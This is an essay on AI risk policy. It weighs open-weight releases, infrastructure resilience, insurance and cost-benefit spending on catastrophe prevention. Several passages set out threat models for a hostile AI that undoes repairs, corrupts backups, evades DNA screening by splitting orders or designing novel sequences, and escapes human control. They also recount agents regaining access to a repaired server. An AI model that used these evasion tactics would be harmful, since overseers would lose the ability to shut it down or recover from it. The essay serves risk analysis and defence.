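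A model can score far below the best closed models and still be only months behind them, because closed models have improved so quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also took over the whole network once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so.

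AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do, holding back a model with Mythos Preview's abilities gives defenders roughly four to seven months. That is enough time to repair between 800 and all 1,000 of the flaws in the earlier example, but not to replace old equipment in every hospital.

An American or British ban on publishing weights would do little to limit access, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all come from Chinese companies and would remain available. It would also deprive researchers and small companies of domestic alternatives. A ban could achieve more as part of an international agreement, perhaps one with shared control of the chips needed for training.

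The short gap also weakens the case for SL5 as a defence against cyberattacks. If anyone can download an equally good hacking model half a year later, billion-dollar protection against theft delays the danger by half a year. The delay could matter far more for a model that automates AI research, because a thief could use those months to build a better model, more dangerous than the open one released later.

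### When wider access cannot be undone

The two risks can lead to different decisions about publishing a model's weights, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose further testing would take m months, and publishing the model instead of only hosting it would bring a benefit of b per month. Suppose also that the testing has a probability p of revealing a serious danger, in which case it would prevent a loss of L. Waiting is worthwhile if the expected loss prevented, pL, is greater than the benefit forgone, mb.

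Suppose publication is worth $100 million a month and the tests take six months. Waiting then costs $600 million. If waiting has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cause more than $60 billion in damage. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to RAND's report. Waiting to prevent one attack of that size would make sense only if the chance of preventing it were above about 6%, whereas a tiny fraction of 1% would be enough for a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity. All these figures except NotPetya's are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Open models are only months behind, so somebody often will, and waiting then prevents much less harm.

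The harm from publication also changes with time. A model should become less useful to hackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find, though this may be slow because many people do not install fixes. The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years. But a published model can also become more dangerous than tests before publication showed, because users with more money, or better tools for directing the model, might get more out of the same weights. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

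Hosted access for approved defenders is a partial compromise. Anthropic can admit thousands of security professionals to its new programme and still remove any of them or switch the model off. Hosted access works less well for defenders who cannot share their data or whose requests the provider's filter blocks. Narayanan and Kapoor have these defenders in mind, among others, when they prefer resilience to nonproliferation.

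Someone concerned only with cyberattacks and someone concerned about catastrophe could both have supported holding back Mythos Preview in April 2026. They might disagree a year later about publishing the weights of an equally capable model. By then defenders might have fixed most of the flaws it could find, and the benefits to hospitals, researchers and small companies would be a strong argument for publication. The person worried about catastrophe would still want to know whether anyone could switch the model off if it turned out to be capable of something worse.

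## Preparing infrastructure and services to withstand attacks and failures

Keeping a powerful model out of attackers' hands gains a few months at best, so hospitals, power companies and governments also have to prepare for attacks that succeed. They already prepare for storms, accidents and hackers. How much this would help against an AI system nobody could control depends mainly on whether the system could also stop people from recovering.

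### Planning for consequences whatever the cause

A hospital that loses electricity needs a generator whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or an engineer's mistake. Many governments therefore practise all-hazards planning, which prepares for the consequences that emergencies share, such as a loss of power or communications. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) has separate entries for a cyberattack on the electricity network, a physical attack on it and an accidental failure, but backup generators and emergency fuel help in all three.

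The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment, and the latest edition covers 87 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for deliberate acts, and score its impact from 1 to 5. Departments and local emergency planners then use the scenarios to write response plans, as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains.

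The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has new scenarios for cyberattacks and digital failures. A data centre might need several weeks to recover from an attack and a water company several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government treats AI itself as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses 26 such risks, mostly by imagining possible futures, because the government finds probabilities less useful for them.

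An AI catastrophe doesn't fit well among either the chronic risks or the worst-case scenarios. It could be sudden, so it isn't obviously chronic, but officials who consider it a highly unlikely extreme would exclude it from the worst-case scenarios. People dispute whether it is that unlikely. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is spread evenly over time, the chance within five years is at least 5%. That would put AI catastrophe in the same band, 5% to 25%, as a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. On the impact scale, human extinction could score no higher than a national power cut, which already gets the top score.

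Pandemic planning is a good test of whether one system can serve events of very different sizes. The laboratories that identify a local outbreak also track a pandemic, and hospitals use the same protective equipment for both. Before 2023, the UK planned mainly for an illness like influenza and assumed that much of the plan would also suit other respiratory diseases. In the 2025 register, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been" for COVID-19. The government now uses more varied scenarios.

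Scale was a problem as well as the type of disease. Health officials can trace every contact of a few dozen patients, but in the current pandemic scenario half the population, or about 34 million people, would fall ill, including many nurses, drivers and power engineers. Plans for a small outbreak and a pandemic include many of the same measures, but a country that bought only enough supplies for a small outbreak would run out within days in a pandemic.

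### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

The NotPetya cyberattack began in Ukraine on June 27, 2017. Attackers had broken into the maker of a popular Ukrainian accounting program and hidden malicious code in its updates. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as the Russian military. Once inside a company, the code spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including computers that had the fix. It then scrambled the infected computers' disks, with no working way to reverse the damage.

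After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Staff meanwhile handled most of the company's cargo by hand, and volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk was also lucky that one copy of the directory that controlled access to its network survived, on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. The attack destroyed every other copy. RAND's report on model weights put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

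The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 did similar damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers an automatic update with a memory error that crashed Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that 8.5 million devices had crashed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. According to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, the true number was probably higher because Microsoft counted only customers who shared their crash reports.

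The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage would cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024). Parametrix's chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, Neowin reported, and healthcare companies had the largest share of the Fortune 500 losses. The failure of so few machines did this much damage because airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them. Computer Weekly blamed the concentration of essential technology among a few large suppliers.

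Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, because many could not start up properly to receive a fix. Technicians often had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file. About a week later, more than 97% were running again. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its competitors and cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike accused Delta of using the outage as an excuse for its own failings, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*.

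| Preparation | Against NotPetya | Against the CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes quickly | Blocks one of the two ways it spread | No help |
| Releasing updates in stages | Helps only if someone finds the hidden code early | Limits the crash to the first group of machines |
| Segmenting the network, so that one part cannot freely reach another | Slows the spread inside a company | Little help, because the update came straight from the supplier |
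| Keeping backups offline | Makes rebuilding much faster | Less help, because most data survived |
| Being able to work by hand | Keeps part of the service running | Keeps part of the service running |

Companies that promptly installed Microsoft's fix were safer from NotPetya, but an automatic update caused the CrowdStrike outage. Releasing updates in stages is a reasonable compromise. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines and noticed the problem there, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a staged release leaves the other 99% exposed for longer to any flaw the update fixes, and that delay becomes more dangerous as AI gets faster at turning known flaws into attacks.

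Working by hand is the only preparation in the table that helped equally in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the computers failed. It is also expensive, because a company has to keep paper forms, train staff in procedures they almost never use, and employ more people than it needs on a normal day.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to build on this kind of preparation. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares it with three other ways to govern a new technology, all from a list by the researchers Marchant and Stevens. A government can analyse risks in advance or restrict a technology as a precaution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use it. A government can also make companies pay for harm afterwards, but the cause of the harm is often uncertain,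 and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

The main advantage of resilience, the fourth approach, is that nobody has to predict the attack. A city with spare water tankers can use them after a cyberattack by criminals, an accident caused by an AI agent, or a burst pipe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they think governments could not enforce it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which inspectors can track, and preventing their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and training a model to a given level of ability becomes cheaper every year, so a government trying to keep that ability scarce would have to watch more and more people. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reasonable people can disagree about export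 controls on chips, but they expect such controls to delay wide access by months at most.

They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because one stolen model or one cheaper training method could defeat it. A country that had relied on it would have done little else to protect its hospitals, so the theft would do more harm there than in a country that had spent the money on defending them.

The AI Futures Project questions whether wide access to AI makes a government better able to respond to surprises. It suggests that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good objection to spreading powerful AI as widely as possible, but it does not apply to generators or offline backups. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this distinction, since they expect most resilience measures to help in any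 future but would pursue open model releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute focuses more on why so little of this has happened. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to share warnings, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that experts use AI to test these organisations' defences, and that rewards for reporting flaws extend beyond technology companies' products. They admit that the American government has a poor record at this sort of coordination.

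That admission weakens their case, since a good plan that depends on thousands of organisations may achieve less than a cruder one that binds five companies. The weakness matters most in the next few years, because a hospital may take longer to replace its old equipment than an AI company takes to release a more dangerous model.

The UK has started some of this work. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes an exercise in which an organisation combines several long-term risks, such as ransomware designed by AI and a shortage of security staff, and works out how they could affect it over 20 years or more. The government also plans a national campaign in late 2026 to help households prepare for cyberattacks and other emergencies. Exercises and campaigns cost much less than new equipment, so they are weak evidence that organisations will pay for the rest of the work.

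### An attacker about as capable as skilled people

Suppose a group of AI agents attacks a regional water company. Each agent is about as good as a skilled human hacker, and the group has no special power over the physical world. Nearly everything the company has done to prepare for human attackers still works. Patches close the flaws the agents know about. A segmented network can keep a break-in at the billing office from reaching the pumps. The agents cannot erase an unplugged backup disk, and workers can open a valve by hand while engineers rebuild the computers.

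The agents would still be faster and more numerous than a human gang, as the ones at Hugging Face were. A security team that can investigate two serious intrusions a month would be overwhelmed by 20. The company would need more of each preparation than it does today, including automatic ways to disconnect an infected part of the network at night. Ordinary cyber risk justifies buying them, because criminals can use AI agents too.

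Defences against biological attacks would also help against an AI catastrophe. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so DNA screening is only one of several ways to stop an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts use AI to try to get past these controls. The existing threat of bioterrorism already justifies much of this. These measures could also prevent far more harm in a catastrophe than any measure against cyberattacks, because a disease can spread without computers and kill people on a scale that no network failure has approached.

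### An attacker that interferes with recovery

Recovery after NotPetya was possible because the malicious code did its damage and then did nothing else. Engineers could rebuild a computer and expect it to keep working. A more capable attacker could watch the repairs and undo them.

A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose that each day staff restore a share r of the disabled computers, and the attacker disables a share a of the working ones. The proportion out of service eventually settles at a/(a + r). After NotPetya, a fell to zero and companies recovered completely. If staff restore 20% a day, a fifth of the computers stay out of service when the attacker disables 5% a day, and four-fifths when the attacker disables 80%. These figures are invented, and real staff would disconnect the network before it reached this point, but the model shows why good backups alone do not guarantee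 recovery.

The July 2026 incident included a mild example of this, when agents twice regained access to the server that OpenAI had repaired. None of them were trying to prevent repairs. A system that was trying to prevent them could slowly corrupt a company's records for a year before it attacked, so that every recent backup was useless. It could also find flaws faster than people could fix them. To get past DNA screening, it could design a dangerous sequence that resembled nothing on the screening list, or divide a DNA order among several suppliers.

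The AI Futures Project expects ordinary defences to fail against a hostile superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A strong password is enough against everyone else, but the Mossad would find another way in, and the project thinks a hostile superintelligence would too. The project is concerned with controlling AI systems and does not discuss repairing power grids, but its argument also applies to repairs. Engineers need working phones, trustworthy software and accurate instructions, and a superhuman attacker could interfere with all of them.

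Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have better AI too, and advantages over attackers, such as being able to examine a suspect model's internal workings. Defenders can also use many independent layers of protection. This is persuasive if defenders have capable systems that they can trust, but the AI Futures Project worries that defenders will not have such systems unless developers make a deliberate effort.

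A barrier that will eventually fail can still be worth having for the delay it causes. In one version of the *AI 2027* scenario, humanity survives partly because of a mediocre control system. The value of the delay depends on what people can do in that time. Suppose segmented networks and physical locks slow an AI system down by ten days. That is long enough if monitors detect it on the second day and officials need three more days to agree to cut power to its data centres, but not if it stays hidden for two weeks.

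Manual fallback would also make it easier for a government to shut down large data centres or disconnect parts of the internet in an AI emergency, a benefit that discussions of cyberattacks rarely mention. Officials would hesitate to take these steps if hospitals and food suppliers could not operate without those systems. If those services could run by hand for two weeks, officials could act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm would do less harm. A water company that practises working without its network therefore makes it slightly easier to stop a dangerous AI system, even if it is preparing only for ransomware.

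Resilience can reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by preventing a temporary disruption from becoming a permanent loss of control. It can do very little once an AI system has spread beyond the places that people can switch off, or no longer needs their cooperation. Spare parts and stockpiles might keep survivors alive after that, but they would not restore human control.

### Insurance and government backstops

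Insurance is a financial form of resilience. It works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million in a cyberattack. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never receive more than 25, so $250 million in reserve is enough. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same software, which has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but if the shared software fails, the insurer needs $10 billion at once.

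Insurers limit what they cover. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, or $540 million to $1.08 billion (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured (Gorelick, 2024). Policies may also exclude acts of war. After NotPetya, insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck because they blamed the Russian government for the attack. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

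Governments can help cover losses that are too large for private companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a programme under which the federal government pays much of the cost once insured losses from terrorism pass a certain level. The law now limits total losses under the programme to $100 billion a year. A similar arrangement could cover a cyberattack that hit thousands of companies. A government can borrow more than any insurer, and it can recover the money over many years from taxpayers and policyholders who were not badly hurt.

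Insurance and government compensation both depend on people outside the disaster to pay. An insurer collects from customers who had no accident, and a government collects from regions and generations that escaped the damage. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would leave too few of these people to pay, and perhaps no courts or banks to handle the claims. If people survived but had permanently lost control, an AI system might decide whether money still had any value. A larger financial backstop would not help, because the people who promised to pay would be victims too.

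Insurers could still cover the smaller accidents that might come first, such as an escaped agent that does $50 million of damage to a hosting company. They could charge less to a developer with well-isolated test systems, but the premium would reflect only the damage the insurer might have to pay for, not the small chance that an escape leads to catastrophe.

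## How much to spend when the probability is small and disputed

An insurer can exclude the worst outcomes from its coverage, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's cost with the monetary value of the harm it is expected to prevent.

Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, an organisation should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects from breaches. A company that expects to lose $1 million a year to hackers should spend at most about $370,000 a year on security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and adds that the best amount is often far lower, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. A government would find the rule harder to apply to an AI catastrophe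 because it doesn't know the expected loss or how much its spending would lower the risk.

### Cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should treat catastrophes the way they already treat road accidents and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

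The calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 17%.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade, because (1 − 0.0185)^10 is about 0.83.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. Each person's chance of dying in one this decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which leaves about 1%. That is ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.
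4. A set of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
5. These measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
6. At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
7. The government pays at once but the benefit may come only after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

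The $7 million in step 6 is a value of a statistical life, the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks or demand for accepting them. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $700 a year to do a job that is expected to kill one of them each year, the value is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure and about $7 million as its lowest.

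On these numbers the measures are worth buying, and they would break even if they lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. If the reduction is 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The result is less relevant to AI than it seems, because almost $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise goes to defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. The pandemic measures would also be justified without the risk of a catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points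 is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures' yearly cost. The overlap claim therefore holds up well for pandemics, but testing it for AI requires a separate calculation.

### Future generations and refuges

Many people who want governments to prevent human extinction are longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. In a well-known argument, longtermists claim that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument because many people reject its premise, and because a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy could keep doing for long.

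They also think they can do without it, because the deaths of billions of living people are bad enough to justify much more spending. About 80% of the benefit in their calculation goes to Americans who are already alive. They argue that spending beyond that level would reduce the risk only a little, since the best measures would already be funded and later ones would have less risk left to prevent. For example, a dangerous pathogen with a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of then destroying civilisation poses a combined risk of 1%. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the second removes only a quarter of a point.

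Refuges are the main exception. These are large, well-supplied shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They would save so few people alive today that they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, and make sense mainly to someone who cares whether humanity continues. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much humanity's survival matters to them. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

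Ord objected that concern for future people need not lead to extreme demands, because someone can value people equally whenever they live and still believe that a government may ask only so much of its present citizens. He also pointed out that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons that concern the past, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. His own proposals are moderate. He wants the world to raise its spending on such risks from less than 0.001% of annual output to about 0.1%, and perhaps eventually to 1%. The package of $400 billion over ten years comes to about 0.14% of US output a year, close to Ord's first target.

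One of the chapter's authors answered that such moral views give a government too little guidance, because they set no minimum for how much risk each billion dollars has to remove. That is a fair point about budgeting, but it matters less if nobody can estimate how much risk the spending would remove.

### The same calculation for AI alone

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is too high to settle what a government should do if catastrophe is unlikely. The lowest estimate from a serious forecasting exercise is a better test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

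Spread evenly over the 78 years, that risk is about 0.05% a decade, or roughly 160,000 expected American deaths. Cutting it by a tenth would save 16,000 lives in expectation. At a round $10 million a life and without discounting, that reduction would be worth $160 billion over the decade, or $16 billion a year.

The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Cutting these losses by a tenth would save about $2.1 billion a year, about an eighth of the value of cutting the extinction risk by a tenth.

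The comparison is rough because the FBI's figure leaves out unreported crimes, most spying and any attack that caused deaths rather than financial losses, but includes a lot of fraud that better network security would not prevent. If the true cost of cyberattacks were eight times the recorded one, the two risks would be equally large. Even so, an extinction risk that most people would call negligible is at least comparable to the cyber losses that governments already take seriously. If the same amount of money could reduce both risks by the same proportion, a government that ignored the extinction risk would be making a large mistake.

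Newer forecasts point the same way. Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast the technology improves by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
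| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If exactly a tenth of people died, these forecasts would imply roughly 90,000 expected American deaths per decade with slow progress and 450,000 with rapid progress. Both figures are minimums, because the catastrophe could kill far more people. The 2022 estimate falls between the two. The figures also spread the risk evenly over the century, which understates the near-term risk in the rapid case, where the experts put a tenth of the century's risk before the end of 2030.

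The experts also expect cybercrime to grow, with losses reported to the FBI reaching $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Rapid progress raises their forecast of cyber losses by about half, but multiplies their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by five.

### What a measure costing 1% of GDP has to achieve

We can also calculate how much a measure must reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The following figures are hypothetical.

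American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so a measure that costs 1% of it costs each person $850 a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the measure breaks even when it lowers each person's annual chance of death by $850 / $10,000,000, or about 0.0085 percentage points. It has to lower the annual chance of a catastrophe by the same amount if the catastrophe would kill everyone, and by twice that if it would kill half the population.

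Whether that is a lot depends on how large the risk was to begin with. The table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies and spreads it evenly over time. Two rows come from a project in which people who disagreed about AI worked together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%.

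| Estimate | Risk per year, in percentage points | Share of the risk that the measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group: 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016 | More than all of it |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005 | More than all of it |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04 | 22% |
| Ord: 10% in a century | 0.1 | 8% |
| Concerned group: 20% by 2100 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | Over 1 | Under 1% |

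Whether to adopt a measure this expensive, about $280 billion a year, depends on the disputed probability. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should reject the measure even if it would make AI perfectly safe, while someone who agrees with Hubinger should accept it even if it would barely help.

The disputed probability matters much less when a programme is cheap. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package costs at most $1 billion a year. It would break even by removing about 1/160 of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate, or about 1/50 on the sceptical group's. Both camps could therefore support it if they thought it would help even slightly. Alignment research does little against today's hackers, but that is a weak objection to a budget of this size, though it could be a strong one to a budget a hundred times larger.

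The method can overstate how much to spend, because the value of a statistical life comes from small risks and people cannot keep paying at the same rate to avoid larger ones. At $10 million a life, a person should give up $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. The method also understates some losses because it counts only deaths. If an AI system took permanent control of the world and kept everyone alive, that would be an AI catastrophe, but the calculated loss would be zero. The American figures also omit the benefit to other countries. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. It would be too expensive for the United States alone but a good purchase for a group of countries that shared the bill.

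### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not make this kind of calculation at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar past events, but there are none. Another is to use a well-tested theory, which partly takes the place of past events for asteroids. Physicists can work out how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small ones, and can calculate how much damage an impact would do. No such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the resulting estimates vary enormously. After months of trying to persuade one another in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at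 least a hundred times smaller.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but such events almost never happen, so the error hardly affects the score. With one common scoring method, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better. An underestimate can severely hurt a forecaster's score if the event occurs, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher number.

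How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes two surveys of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was 2%. When they completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first estimate is 600,000 times the second. The forecasters in the tournament were better informed than the public, but they too had little evidence to anchor their estimates.

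Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess about the probability of catastrophe isn't such a reason. Restricting open models, for example, would be a loss for the companies and researchers who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cost-benefit analysis makes the problem worse, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% guess seems to justify drastic policies such as stopping AI development.

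Molly Hickman, a forecaster then working at the prediction website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", but readers may take that word to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast. Giving a number at least lets others see what someone believes and how far new evidence changes that belief.

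Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Respected publications disagreed in the weeks before about whether it would happen, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by February 11. This shows that forecasts can be useful for an event with few close precedents. The example is less helpful for defending forecasts of extinction, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for many political events. The forecasters on Ukraine could watch troops gathering at a border and learned within weeks whether they had been right.

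Hickman is right that a government cannot avoid the question by declining to put a number on the risk, because spending nothing on a measure treats its benefit as smaller than its cost. But the government can decide without trusting any single forecast, by finding the probability below which the measure isn't worth its cost. For a research programme that costs $1 billion a year, that probability is lower than almost any estimate from the tournament, provided the research is reasonably effective. For a measure that costs 1% of GDP, it falls in the middle of the disputed range, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is very strong in that case.

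People disagree much less about smaller-scale harm. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters, who most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. A government can therefore justify preparing for such events without resolving the argument about extinction.

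### The effect of a measure is harder to estimate than the risk

A government can't decide what to buy from the probability of catastrophe alone. It also needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley's figure for their own measures, 0.1 percentage points, is a judgement. They support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. That may be right, particularly for pandemics, where people understand how vaccines and protective equipment work. For AI, nobody has shown how much any given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

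Economists who recommend much larger budgets make strong assumptions about what the money would buy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that with a risk of around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. They assume that this spending buys complete safety and protects a future in which AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, which makes survival worth more. No policy on offer promises complete safety, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on what safety is worth than to a budget.

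In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones allows for spending that works imperfectly. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his central case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, even with no value placed on future generations. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was low or the spending achieved too little.

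These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In his model, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of a life against one year of income. In the published version of his chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

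Jones's assumptions are more useful for seeing how much depends on how effective the spending is. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs $8,500 per person, so it has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points to be worth the money. In the central case, where the probability of catastrophe is 1%, it lowers the risk by only about 0.03 points. At the top of Jones's range, the probability is still 1%, but spending a full year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk, compared with half in the central case. Spending 1% a year for a decade would then lower the risk by about 0.18 points and be worth twice what it costs. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones acknowledges that he cannot give the exact right number.

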